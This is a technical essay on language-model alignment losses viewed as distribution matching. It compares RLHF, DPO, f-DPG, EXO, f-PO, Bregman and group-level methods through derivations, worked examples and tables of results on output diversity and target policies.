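The method produced more varied text than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty on 17 tasks in which every text had to meet a condition, though it met the conditions slightly less often. In one task, which required very positive text, 4,418 of the reinforcement learning model's 10,000 samples were the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism. But the methods differed in both target and divergence, so we cannot tell from this comparison which of these caused the difference in results.

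### Reinforcement learning as distribution matching

The first section's result, that RLHF minimises the reverse KL from the policy to its target, connects the two approaches. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues proved it to make this connection, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on training black-box agents, repeats the proof.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula for the target policy as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence, and the target policy as the posterior. This separates two failures that are easy to confuse. The target may not describe what people want, or the policy may approximate a good target poorly.

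They further argue that RLHF works because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises reward. Maximising reward alone makes a model collapse onto its top-scoring responses, and the method of Khalifa and colleagues works even though it isn't reinforcement learning. They concede that their view offers little guidance on practical choices such as hyperparameters.

### The f-DPG update

If both methods match a target, one can hold the target fixed and change only the divergence. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, do this with an algorithm called f-DPG, which works for any f-divergence. It relies on the identity

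$$\nabla D_f(\pi,\pi^*)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)\nabla\log\pi(y)\right].$$

The average is over the policy's own responses, so nobody has to sample from the target. Write the target as $\pi^*=P/Z$, where $P$ is the part that one can compute, such as $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Sample a response $y$ from the policy.
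2. Compute the importance weight $P(y)/\pi(y)$.
3. Average the weights of all samples so far. This estimates $Z$, because the average of $P/\pi$ over the policy's responses is $\sum_y P(y)$.
4. Compute the pseudo-reward, $-f'(\pi(y)/\pi^*(y))$, using the estimated $Z$, and subtract a baseline, usually the average pseudo-reward. The baseline reduces noise without changing the expected gradient.
5. Change the log-probability of $y$ in proportion to the result, upwards if it is positive and downwards if it is negative.

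(The pseudocode in the paper has a plus sign in the last step where reducing the divergence requires a minus.)

The three responses from the first section, A, B and C, have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The policy starts as the reference model and writes them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. With $\beta=1$, their importance weights are 1, 2.7 and 7.4. If ten samples contain six As, three Bs and one C, their average weight is 2.15, the true $Z$. If they contain six As, four Bs and no C, the average is 1.69.

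The effect of an error in $Z$ depends on the divergence. Under reverse KL, $\log Z$ only adds a constant to every pseudo-reward, which doesn't change the expected gradient, so RLHF doesn't require computing $Z$. Under forward KL, $Z$ rescales the whole gradient for a given prompt. Under Jensen-Shannon and total variation, $Z$ changes the responses' pseudo-rewards relative to each other, so a poor estimate can push the policy in the wrong direction.

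The table gives the pseudo-rewards in terms of $w=\pi^*/\pi$, with constants added so that those for forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon are zero when the policy and target agree. Go and colleagues define Jensen-Shannon without the factor of one half, which doubles its pseudo-reward.

| Divergence | Pseudo-reward | Response 100 times too rare | Response 100 times too common |
|---|---|---|---|
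| Forward KL | $w-1$ | +99 | −0.99 |
| Reverse KL | $\log w$ | +4.6 | −4.6 |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\tfrac12\log\frac{1+w}{2}$ | +1.96 | −0.34 |
| Total variation | $+\tfrac12$ if $w>1$, $-\tfrac12$ if $w<1$ | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Under forward KL, one under-produced response can outweigh everything else in a batch, so the gradient is noisy. Of the four divergences, only reverse KL puts no limit on the penalty for over-producing a response. Go and colleagues suggest that this pushes the policy away from responses with low target probability and makes it concentrate on fewer responses. Total variation gives every response a reward of the same size, even when the policy is already close to the target, which adds noise late in training.

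### What changing the divergence did

Go and colleagues tested these four divergences on 13 tasks, mostly with GPT-2 models of 117 million parameters. The rewards came from word lists, classifiers and automatic checks, not human preferences.

In the task closest to RLHF, a sentiment classifier supplied the reward and $\beta$ was 0.1. Training with reverse KL produced the most positive text and the lowest entropy. It reached the lowest reverse KL but did not reduce the other three divergences, whereas training with any of the others reduced all four. Across tasks, reverse KL gave high alignment (the policy scored well on the desired feature) with low diversity, and forward KL gave the opposite. Jensen-Shannon fell between them, and no other divergence ever beat it on both alignment and diversity.

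These differences vary by task. When the goal was to make the model use a particular word, reverse KL lowered entropy, but the diversity of the generated sentences did not differ significantly. Forward KL performed worst on this task even when Go and colleagues scored the models by forward KL, probably because its gradients are noisy. Reverse KL does not work if the target gives any text zero probability.

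Go and colleagues also tried a target with the same architecture as the policy, so that the policy could match it exactly. With reverse KL, the policy still lost entropy early in training, but it later recovered and covered the rest of the target. Forward KL still lagged. So the difference comes partly from what a network can represent and partly from noise in training. The divergences ranked in the same order in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

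### Targets over a group of responses

Recent methods define a target over a small group of sampled responses, which avoids estimating $Z$ over all possible responses. They build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. The three methods below take their rewards from programs that check or score an answer, not from human preferences.

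**DMPO.** Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, give the $i$-th of $G$ responses the target probability $t_i=\exp(r_i/\tau)/\sum_j\exp(r_j/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a temperature. On the policy's side, they take each response's average log-probability per token, exponentiate it and rescale, which gives $s_i$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}+\frac{\lambda}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(t_i-s_i)^2.$$

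The second term is meant as a stand-in for forward KL, whose gradient contains the ratio $t_i/s_i$ and can become arbitrarily large.

This target does not depend on the reference model. With $\tau=1$, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 always give target probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. The policy's log-probabilities are averaged over tokens, so if two 400-token responses differ in reward by 0.1, a perfect match at $\tau=1$ makes their average log-probabilities per token differ by 0.1 and their total log-probabilities differ by 40. The better response is then $e^{40}$ times as likely. A perfect match therefore does not make the probabilities of whole responses proportional to $\exp(r/\tau)$, contrary to what Li and colleagues state about the policy.

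The comparison of DMPO with GRPO used 7-billion-parameter models trained on hard optimisation puzzles, such as finding a short tour through a set of cities. The main score, the quality ratio, compares each solution with one from a conventional solver and counts invalid solutions as zero. DMPO scored 43.9% against GRPO's 40.1% on text puzzles, and 43.1% against 38.4% on puzzles given as images. On six mathematics benchmarks, DMPO's average accuracy was 44.5% against GRPO's 42.5%.

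It is less clear that more variety caused the gains. Dividing the quality ratio by the share of valid solutions gives the average quality of the valid ones. On the image puzzles, this was about 70% for DMPO and 69% for GRPO, so nearly all the improvement there came from producing more valid solutions. The matching term alone scored 38.5%, almost the same as GRPO. DMPO also had lower entropy than GRPO, and Li and colleagues interpret this as confident reasoning with "structured diversity".

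**Alpha-divergence preference optimisation.** Wang (2025), in *APO*, also uses an exponential target, but applies it to GRPO's standardised scores. If two of eight responses are correct and the temperature is 1, the target gives each correct response 38.5% and each wrong one 3.8%. The policy's side measures how much each response's log-probability has changed since the previous update, again rescaled to sum to one over the group. The loss is the alpha-divergence,

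$$D_\alpha(t,s)=\frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\Big(1-\sum_i t_i^{\alpha}s_i^{1-\alpha}\Big),$$

which approaches forward KL as $\alpha$ goes to 1 and reverse KL as $\alpha$ goes to 0. One version starts at 0.9 and moves towards 0.35 only while the policy is both confident and improving. Values below about 0.3 made entropy collapse without a clear gain in reward.

Because each update starts from the previous policy, training has no fixed final target. Each step multiplies the odds of better responses again, so the policy can keep getting narrower whichever divergence training uses.

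Wang trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. Three versions of APO and two earlier methods all finished with an average reward of about 0.6 to 0.7. The choice of divergence made little difference to reward on this task, and Wang did not measure how varied the answers were.

**Inverse probability scaling.** Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, choose a different target, in which the probability of an outcome is proportional to its reward:

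$$\pi^*(o)=\frac{r(o)}{\sum_{o'}r(o')}.$$

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a common outcome receives more updates because it is sampled more often, and these updates make it more common still. Sinha and colleagues cancel this effect by dividing each reward by the outcome's share of the group of sampled responses, then run GRPO as usual. Suppose 12 of 16 responses reach outcome A, 4 reach outcome B, and both outcomes earn a reward of 1. After scaling, each A response earns 1.33 and each B response earns 4, so the rewards for each outcome total 16.

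The main test was HypoSpace, a benchmark that measures what share of a problem's many valid answers a model finds over repeated samples. Compared with GRPO, the method raised this share from 16.0% to 43.9% on causal graphs, from 31.6% to 90.0% on three-dimensional reconstruction, and from 9.5% to 60.7% on Boolean programs. In a drug-design test, it found 7,371 different high-scoring molecules, compared with 5,695 for an established method. These results are stronger evidence of variety than DMPO's, because the tests count distinct correct outcomes.

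The method would be difficult to apply to human preferences. A Bradley-Terry reward model fixes rewards only up to an added constant, but this target depends on that constant. Rewards of 1 and 2 give odds of 1 to 2, for example, but adding 10 to both makes the odds nearly even. The method also requires a way to tell when two responses reach the same outcome. In open conversation almost every response is unique, so all the shares would be equal and the scaling would have no effect unless someone first grouped responses by meaning.

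The estimated shares are rough even when outcomes can be checked. On causal graphs, groups of four recovered 17.6% of the valid answers. Groups of 16 recovered between 33% and 44%, depending on a floor that stops rare outcomes from receiving very large weights. Larger groups did no better.

### When the target itself is narrow

Matching a distribution preserves variety only if the target has variety. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) shows how variety can be lost when a model serves as its own teacher. The model answers a question, and a slowly updated copy of it, which also sees a correct answer in its prompt, assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training reduces the reverse KL between the model's next-token distribution and the copy's.

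For a simplified version with a frozen teacher and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, they derive the optimal policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{1}{1+\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{d}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,d)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $d$ is a correct demonstration. The bracket measures how much more likely a response becomes once the model has seen the demonstration. With a reward that is the same for all correct answers, RLHF's target keeps two correct answers in the proportions of the reference model. Here, an answer that resembles the usual demonstrations gains on an equally correct but unusual one.

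This method was compared with GRPO on multiple-choice science questions, which have checkable answers. Pass@1 is average accuracy, and pass@16 is the share of questions answered correctly in at least one of 16 attempts.

| Model | Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

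Pass@16 is a weak measure of useful variety on multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among four options gives at least one right answer in 16 tries 99% of the time. A second experiment, in which models had to find paths through graphs with several valid routes, is more convincing. The models trained with self-distillation used the fewest kinds of route, and they failed almost completely on graphs where the easy routes were often blocked. Giving the teacher more varied demonstrations did not help.

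On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher token-level entropy than GRPO but lower pass@16, so measuring entropy would not have revealed the problem. The result applies to teachers that see sampled correct answers. Nicolicioiu and colleagues did not study teachers that see other information, such as error messages from running code.

### What it costs

These methods have to keep generating new responses as the policy changes, whereas DPO can reuse a fixed dataset. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues needed a million samples to get a small GPT-2 model to use the word "amazing" in half its texts, and four million with larger batches. With the smaller batches, the model never reached that level without a baseline to reduce the variance of the gradient.

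A method that samples from the policy can correct bad responses that no dataset contains, because it can score them and lower their probability when the policy produces them. This works only for responses that the policy samples. A good answer that has become extremely rare may never appear in a group, and then no group-level target can bring it back.

Each sampled response also needs a reward. A program can compute one for a puzzle or a mathematics problem, but preference pairs don't include rewards, so a developer who wants to match a target based on human preferences usually has to train a reward model first. Any error in that model becomes part of the target, and a closer match reproduces it more accurately. Losses such as f-PO and EXO require less sampling because they match distributions over a fixed set of responses.

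## When do pairwise and distribution-matching losses have the same solution?

DPO and RLHF have the same target policy when the Bradley-Terry model holds, but RLHF minimises a divergence between two distributions over responses, while DPO predicts which of two responses won. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) connects the two by supposing that every prompt has many scored responses instead of one pair. The DPO loss then also becomes a divergence, but a different one from RLHF's.

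Two losses with the same solution can rank other policies differently, so they can produce different models if training stops before reaching that solution or the network cannot represent it.

### DPO with many responses

Take $K$ responses to a prompt, all sampled from the reference model, and give each a reward. Two sets of shares describe the group, one from the rewards and one from the policy:

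$$t_i=\frac{\exp(r_i/\beta)}{\sum_j\exp(r_j/\beta)},\qquad s_i=\frac{\pi(y_i)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)}{\sum_j\pi(y_j)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j)}.$$

The generalised DPO loss is the cross-entropy $-\sum_i t_i\log s_i$, which is lowest when the two sets of shares agree.

In the three-response example from the first section, with $\beta=1$, a group containing only A and C has rewards of 0 and 2, so C's share of the exponentiated rewards is 88%. The target policy generates A 28% of the time and C 34%, compared with 60% and 10% for the reference model. The ratios of target to reference probability are therefore 0.46 for A and 3.43 for C, and C's share of their total is also 88%. The shares match even though the target policy generates C only slightly more often than A.

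The link to KL appears as $K$ grows. The average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over responses from the reference model is $\sum_y\pi(y)=1$, so the sum under $s_i$ approaches $K$. The sum under $t_i$ approaches $K\,Z(x)$. This gives

$$s_i\approx\frac{\pi(y_i)}{K\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)},\qquad t_i\approx\frac{\pi^*(y_i)}{K\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)}.$$

Weighting samples from the reference model by $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ amounts to averaging over the target policy, so the cross-entropy becomes

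$$-\sum_i t_i\log s_i\;\approx\;-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]+\log K\;=\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)+\text{constant}.$$

This is forward KL, whereas RLHF minimises reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. To get reverse KL from the same samples, Ji and colleagues swap the two sets of shares. Their loss, efficient exact optimisation (EXO), is $\sum_i s_i\log(s_i/t_i)$, and they prove that its gradient approaches RLHF's, up to a constant factor, as $K$ grows. All the responses come from the frozen reference model, so training needs no reinforcement learning.

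Ordinary DPO does not generally minimise forward KL between the target and the policy, because with $K=2$ the sums are far from their limits. The soft-label loss still has the target policy as its solution if the pairs cover every response, because matching the shares in every pair fixes the odds between all responses. Away from that solution, the loss measures errors in predicted choices, which may not rise and fall with the KL divergence between the whole distributions.

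DPO multiplies the log-ratio by $\beta$ instead of dividing the reward by it. With many responses, the loss therefore approaches the forward KL from $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r)$ to $\pi^{\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\beta}$, each rescaled to sum to one. These two distributions are equal exactly when the policy equals the target, so the solution is unchanged, but the penalty for falling short is much milder. If a response is a thousand times less likely under the policy than under the target, the rescaled distributions differ by a factor of only about two at $\beta=0.1$. Forward KL's reputation for covering every mode is therefore weak evidence about how DPO behaves at a small $\beta$.

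### Why DPO goes by both KL names

The literature describes DPO as both a forward-KL and a reverse-KL method, partly because the names are swapped in f-PO, where Han and colleagues put the policy first in the divergence.

| Loss | Average runs over | Name here and in Ji and colleagues | Name in Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with many responses | Target policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
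| EXO | Policy in training | Reverse KL | Forward KL |

The other reason is that some papers compare the policy with the reference model, while EXO and f-PO compare it with the target. DPO's derivation starts from RLHF's reverse-KL penalty for leaving the reference model, so papers that vary this penalty, such as the one on f-DPO, list DPO under reverse KL. DPO can correctly be labeled reverse KL in the first comparison and forward KL in the second.

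### f-PO with many responses and with two

f-PO extends EXO to any f-divergence. It keeps $\beta$ on the policy's side, as DPO does, so $t_i$ is now proportional to $\exp(r_i)$ and $s_i$ to $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{\beta}$. The loss for a group is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}t_i\,f\!\left(\frac{s_i}{t_i}\right).$$

Han and colleagues use the same argument about sums to show that this loss approaches the f-divergence between the two rescaled distributions as $K$ grows. Even without that limit, the loss for any group of two or more is zero only when the shares match, so with true rewards and full coverage every choice of $f$ leads to the same target policy.

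For ordinary preference pairs, which come without rewards, f-PO sets the winner's share to $1-\varepsilon$ and the loser's to $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.001. The policy's share for the winner is $\sigma(m)$, with $m$ the usual DPO margin, so the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\varepsilon)\,f\!\left(\frac{\sigma(m)}{1-\varepsilon}\right)+\varepsilon\,f\!\left(\frac{\sigma(-m)}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

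This loss is pairwise because it depends on the policy only through $m$. It compares two distributions that each have two outcomes, a win for one response or a win for the other. With the generator $-\log u$ and $\varepsilon$ going to zero, it is the DPO loss. With $u\log u$, it is the pairwise version of EXO.

Han and colleagues favour the version that uses an alpha-divergence, which in their parametrisation approaches EXO's divergence as $\alpha$ goes to 0 and DPO's as $\alpha$ goes to 1. They used $\alpha=0.1$ for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. For the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in their main benchmarks, they used values between 0.925 and 0.99 and replaced DPO's log-ratio with SimPO's score. These two choices make the benchmark version close to SimPO with a little label smoothing.

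### How hard labels change the solution

Replacing true shares with 0.999 and 0.001 changes the solution for most divergences. Suppose there are only two responses, 70% of judges prefer A, and each judge's choice enters the data as a separate hard label. The table shows the $\sigma(m)$ for A that minimises the average loss, with $\varepsilon=0.001$. Jeffrey's divergence is the sum of forward and reverse KL.

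| Divergence | With the true share as the label | With hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (DPO) | 70% | 70% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 70% | 81% |
| Jeffrey | 70% | 84% |
| Reverse KL (EXO) | 70% | 94% |

If the reference model is even and $\beta=1$, these figures are also how often the optimal policy writes A.

Forward KL has the same solution whether it is trained on individual labels or on their average, because the label enters its cross-entropy linearly. Averaging the cross-entropy over seven labels for A and three for B gives the same result as one label of 70% for A. Reverse KL generally lacks this property because it contains the logarithm of the label, and a weighted average of $\log 0.999$ and $\log 0.001$ is not the logarithm of the weighted average.

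For pairwise EXO the best margin has a simple formula. If a share $p$ of judges prefers A, it is

$$m=(2p-1)\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

IPO's best margin is $(2p-1)/2$, so for a single pair, EXO with hard labels has the same solution as IPO up to a constant factor. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, EXO's margin can be at most 6.9, compared with 0.5 for IPO. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 lowers EXO's figure in the table from 94% to 86%. Anyone comparing these losses therefore has to treat $\varepsilon$ as a setting like $\beta$, even though Han and colleagues introduce it only to avoid numerical problems.

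### Matching the odds of a preference

Bregman preference optimisation, Kim and colleagues' family of losses with the same optimum as DPO, compares two odds rather than two distributions over responses. The first is the true odds against the observed choice, $R_{\text{data}}=(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the probability that a judge would choose the winning response. The second is the same odds as predicted by the policy's implicit rewards, $R=e^{-m}$.

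The measure of difference is a Bregman divergence. Pick a strictly convex function $h$, draw its tangent at $R$, and take the gap between the function and the tangent at $R_{\text{data}}$:

$$h(R_{\text{data}})-h(R)-h'(R)\,(R_{\text{data}}-R).$$

The gap is zero only if the two odds are equal. Nobody knows $R_{\text{data}}$ for a given pair, but it drops out. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. In the last term, $R_{\text{data}}$ appears only as a multiplier of $h'(R)$. Averaging over observed choices multiplies it by $p$, and $p\,R_{\text{data}}=1-p$ is the probability of the opposite choice. That part of the average is therefore the same as the average of $h'$ with the two responses swapped, which turns $R$ into $1/R$. What remains is a loss that needs only ordinary labelled pairs:

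$$\mathcal{L}_h=h'(R)\,R-h(R)-h'(1/R).$$

Kim and colleagues prove that the target policy minimises this loss for every valid $h$ if the network can represent the target and every possible comparison has a positive probability. Like forward KL, the loss is linear in the unknown preference, so hard labels give the correct loss on average.

Different choices of $h$ give familiar methods for estimating ratios. A logistic choice gives DPO, and other choices give the Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) and least-squares importance fitting (LSIF). Basu's power divergence is a family of choices that runs from KLIEP at $\lambda = 0$ to LSIF at $\lambda = 1$. Kim and colleagues rescale this family so that its gradients start out the same size as DPO's and call the result SBA.

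The choice of $h$ changes the size of the gradient for a single pair but not its direction. This follows from the chain rule, because the loss depends on the policy through the margin. The same reasoning applies to DPO, IPO and pairwise f-PO, except that some of those losses can reverse the direction. The next table compares the sizes, with each loss scaled to have weight 1 at a margin of zero.

| Loss | Loss for one pair | m = −4 | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
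|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+R)$ | 1.96 | 1.76 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| KLIEP | $R+\log R$ | 28 | 4.2 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| LSIF | $R^2-2/R$ | 1,490 | 27 | 1 | 3.7 | 27 |
| Pairwise EXO, ε = 0.001 | reverse KL | 0.11 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

These losses weight mislabelled pairs very differently, even though they are supposedly meant to achieve much the same thing. A mislabelled pair tends to have a very negative margin once the policy has learned the general pattern. Such a pair would dominate a batch under LSIF, but it gets at most twice its starting weight under DPO and almost no weight under pairwise EXO.

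The right-hand columns show another problem. The weight in a Bregman loss is positive at every margin, so each label pushes the margin up and only opposing labels can stop it. If a pair has a single label, DPO's loss at least levels off at zero, while KLIEP's and LSIF's fall without limit as the margin grows, LSIF's exponentially. Kim and colleagues found unstable gradients and fixed them by not letting $R$ go below 0.01. Once a margin passes 4.6, the clipped value no longer changes with the policy, so the pair stops contributing. The clipping effectively caps the margin, which the optimality theorem does not account for.

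### Does pairwise f-PO lose the target?

Kim and colleagues object that the simpler, pairwise form of f-PO generally does not have the target policy as its solution. The form that uses a reward model and many samples does, they argue, but it takes more compute.

Their conclusion is correct for the hard-label version, but their proof is flawed. Without label smoothing, Jeffrey's divergence gives the loss $(\sigma(m)-1)\log\sigma(m)$. They rewrite this as the negative logarithm of $\sigma(m)^{\sigma(-m)}$, treat that expression as the probability of the observed choice, and conclude that it must equal $p$ at the optimum. But the expression is not a probability, because at a margin of zero it equals 0.71 for each of the two possible choices, and these values sum to 1.41 instead of 1.

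Minimising the loss directly for a 70/30 split gives $\sigma(m)=62\%$, while their equation would give 49%, so neither matches the 70% target. Adding the smoothing that Han and colleagues use gives the 84% in the earlier table, which is too high rather than too low. The objection does not apply to forward KL, or to any $f$ when the labels are the true shares.

IPO deliberately departs from the target to keep margins finite when labels are unanimous, so losing the target isn't necessarily a defect. A smoothed f-PO loss also has a finite best margin in that case. But changing the divergence on paired data then changes both the solution and how training approaches it, so a developer can't attribute any difference in results to mode-seeking or mode-covering alone.

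### Which distribution do the preferences describe?

Pairwise training also matches a distribution in another sense. Won and colleagues restate a result that, with enough data to cover every response, fitting preferences is equivalent to fitting a single distribution proportional to $\exp(r)$. DPO fits the rescaled ratio $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{\beta}$ to this distribution. For three responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the distribution has shares of 9%, 24% and 67%. DPO at $\beta=1$ fits the ratio to those shares, and the policy itself ends at 28%, 38% and 34%. Won and colleagues call the normalised ratio between a target policy and the reference model the differential information distribution, which describes the change that training has to make, not the finished policy.

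This raises the question of what the preferences in a dataset really encode. Suppose a developer takes chosen responses from one source, $\mu_w$, and rejected responses independently from another, $\mu_l$, and labels every pair accordingly. For two responses A and B, the odds that A is the chosen one are $\mu_w(A)\mu_l(B)$ to $\mu_w(B)\mu_l(A)$. Putting these odds into DPO's solution gives

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\mu_w(y)}{\mu_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

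Here the implicit reward measures how the two sources differ, which may have little to do with quality. If the chosen source uses bullet points in 60% of answers and the rejected source in 20%, the odds of bullet points rise sixfold at $\beta=1$, whether or not people prefer them. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) analyses the solution without assuming the Bradley-Terry model and likewise finds that it depends on the chosen and rejected distributions. DPO and RLHF may then converge to very different policies.

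Won and colleagues use the same relationship in reverse. If the chosen responses come from the reference model, the rejected ones should come from a distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi^*)^{\beta}$, which gives extra weight to responses that the target produces less often than the reference model does. In a synthetic test with data built this way, DPO got closer to the target than SimPO and three other losses did. Building such data requires knowing the target in advance, so the result is more useful for explaining DPO than for collecting data.

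### Matching odds token by token

*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies the Bregman approach to single tokens. Its method, TBPO, assumes that at each position the chosen response's token beats the rejected response's token with a probability $p_t$ that follows a Bradley-Terry model.

In DPO, $Z(x)$ cancels only because the two responses share a prompt. After the first few tokens, the two responses have different prefixes, and each prefix has its own sum. With $c_w$ and $c_l$ for the prompt plus the text so far in each response, the optimal odds are

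$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w^t\mid c_w)}{\pi^*(y_l^t\mid c_l)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w^t\mid c_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l^t\mid c_l)}\left(\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{Z(c_l)}{Z(c_w)}.$$

The last factor corrects for one response already being in a better position than the other. Without it, the loss would attribute to the current token an advantage that came from earlier tokens. Nguyen and colleagues estimate the factor either with a small extra network that predicts $\log Z$ or through KL divergences between the policy and the reference model. Setting it to 1 lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score by about two points, though the model still beat DPO.

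The TBPO paper proves that TBPO recovers the best policy at every token, again assuming enough capacity and full coverage. Coverage is a stronger assumption here because it has to extend to pairs of prefixes. The theorem also requires preferences between individual tokens, but judges compare only whole responses, and a response can win despite a bad opening. The paper also treats the probability that a longer passage wins as the product of its token probabilities. Two tokens at 70% each would then give a 49% chance of winning and a 9% chance of losing, which do not add up to 100%. And because the loss stops at the end of the shorter response, it does not train on the remaining tokens of the longer one. TBPO may still be a good training signal, but its optimality result applies to token-level preferences, which nobody has collected.

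### Which conditions hold in practice?

The equivalence proofs assume that the network can represent the target, the data cover every response, the labels reflect the true preference shares, and training reaches the minimum. None of these assumptions fully holds for a real model, and each violation has different consequences.

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO fits the closest reward the network can express, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data. These frequencies help determine the solution when the network's capacity is too limited to express the true reward, but with unlimited data they make no difference if the network can express it.

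Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a reference model that gives them equal probability. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so making A more likely always makes B less likely. If almost all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO correctly learns that A beats C and increases $\theta$, which makes B, the best response, less likely. At $\beta=1$ the policy ends near 67% A, 9% B and 24% C, and its average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85, even with unlimited data and accurate preference shares. RLHF with the true reward would decrease $\theta$, as would DPO if the data compared each pair equally often.

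This one-parameter example proves that the reversal can happen, but not that it is common in networks with billions of parameters. It also shows why the choice of pairwise loss matters. The weights in the earlier table act on pairs much as the counts do here, so when the policy cannot fit every pair, losses that weight the pairs differently lead to different solutions.

Language models also show some evidence of limited capacity. Ji and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a reward model scoring the responses. The soft-label DPO loss gave a worse trade-off between reward and KL with eight responses per prompt than with four, while EXO's results began to converge. They attribute DPO's worse trade-off to forward KL spreading probability between the modes of a target that the network cannot match. If the network could match the target, more responses should have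 helped.

The coverage condition fails most clearly, because one pair per prompt leaves some ratios undetermined, whatever the choice of $f$ or $h$. The many-response versions of EXO and f-PO have better coverage, because a developer with a reward model can keep sampling and scoring new responses. Even then, training provides little information about responses that the reference model almost never generates.

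Soft labels are rare, though a reward model can estimate them. DPO and the other Bregman losses can use hard labels instead, as long as the labels from different judges average to the soft label. With one label per pair, this averaging can only happen across similar pairs, so it depends on how the network generalises.

Finally, developers rarely train until the loss reaches its minimum. Kim and colleagues trained DPO and four other Bregman losses for one epoch from the same starting model, with the same data and the same $\beta$. In theory all five have the same solution, but the entropy of the resulting models ranged from 2.80 for DPO to 3.01 for SBA.

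## What changes when a different divergence ties the model to its starting point?

EXO and the Bregman losses keep RLHF's target policy but change how training approaches it. f-DPO, the method of Wang and colleagues, replaces the reverse-KL penalty for leaving the reference model with a different divergence. This changes the target policy, even with perfect data and unlimited capacity. The new divergence is meant to limit the policy's distance from the reference model, not to bring it to zero.

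### From a new penalty to a pairwise loss

For each prompt, f-DPO starts from

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_f(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The probabilities must add up to one, and none may be negative. Wang and colleagues handle these constraints with Lagrange multipliers, $\lambda(x)$ for the sum and $\alpha(y)\ge 0$ for the sign of each probability. At the optimum, no small change in any probability brings a gain, which means that

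$$r(x,y)=\beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)+\lambda(x)-\alpha(y).$$

Here $f'$ is the slope of the generator, so $\beta f'$ is the extra penalty for making a response slightly more likely. The multiplier $\alpha(y)$ can be positive only if the response has probability zero. If every response keeps some probability, all the $\alpha(y)$ vanish. What remains is $\lambda(x)$, which is the same for every response to the prompt and cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. The loss is then

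$$\mathcal{L}_{f\text{-DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(u_w)-\beta f'(u_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $u_w$ is the chosen response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and $u_l$ is the same ratio for the rejected response.

The loss is still a logistic loss on a difference, and it uses the same four log-probabilities as DPO. For reverse KL, $f'(u)=\log u+1$, and the loss reduces exactly to DPO.

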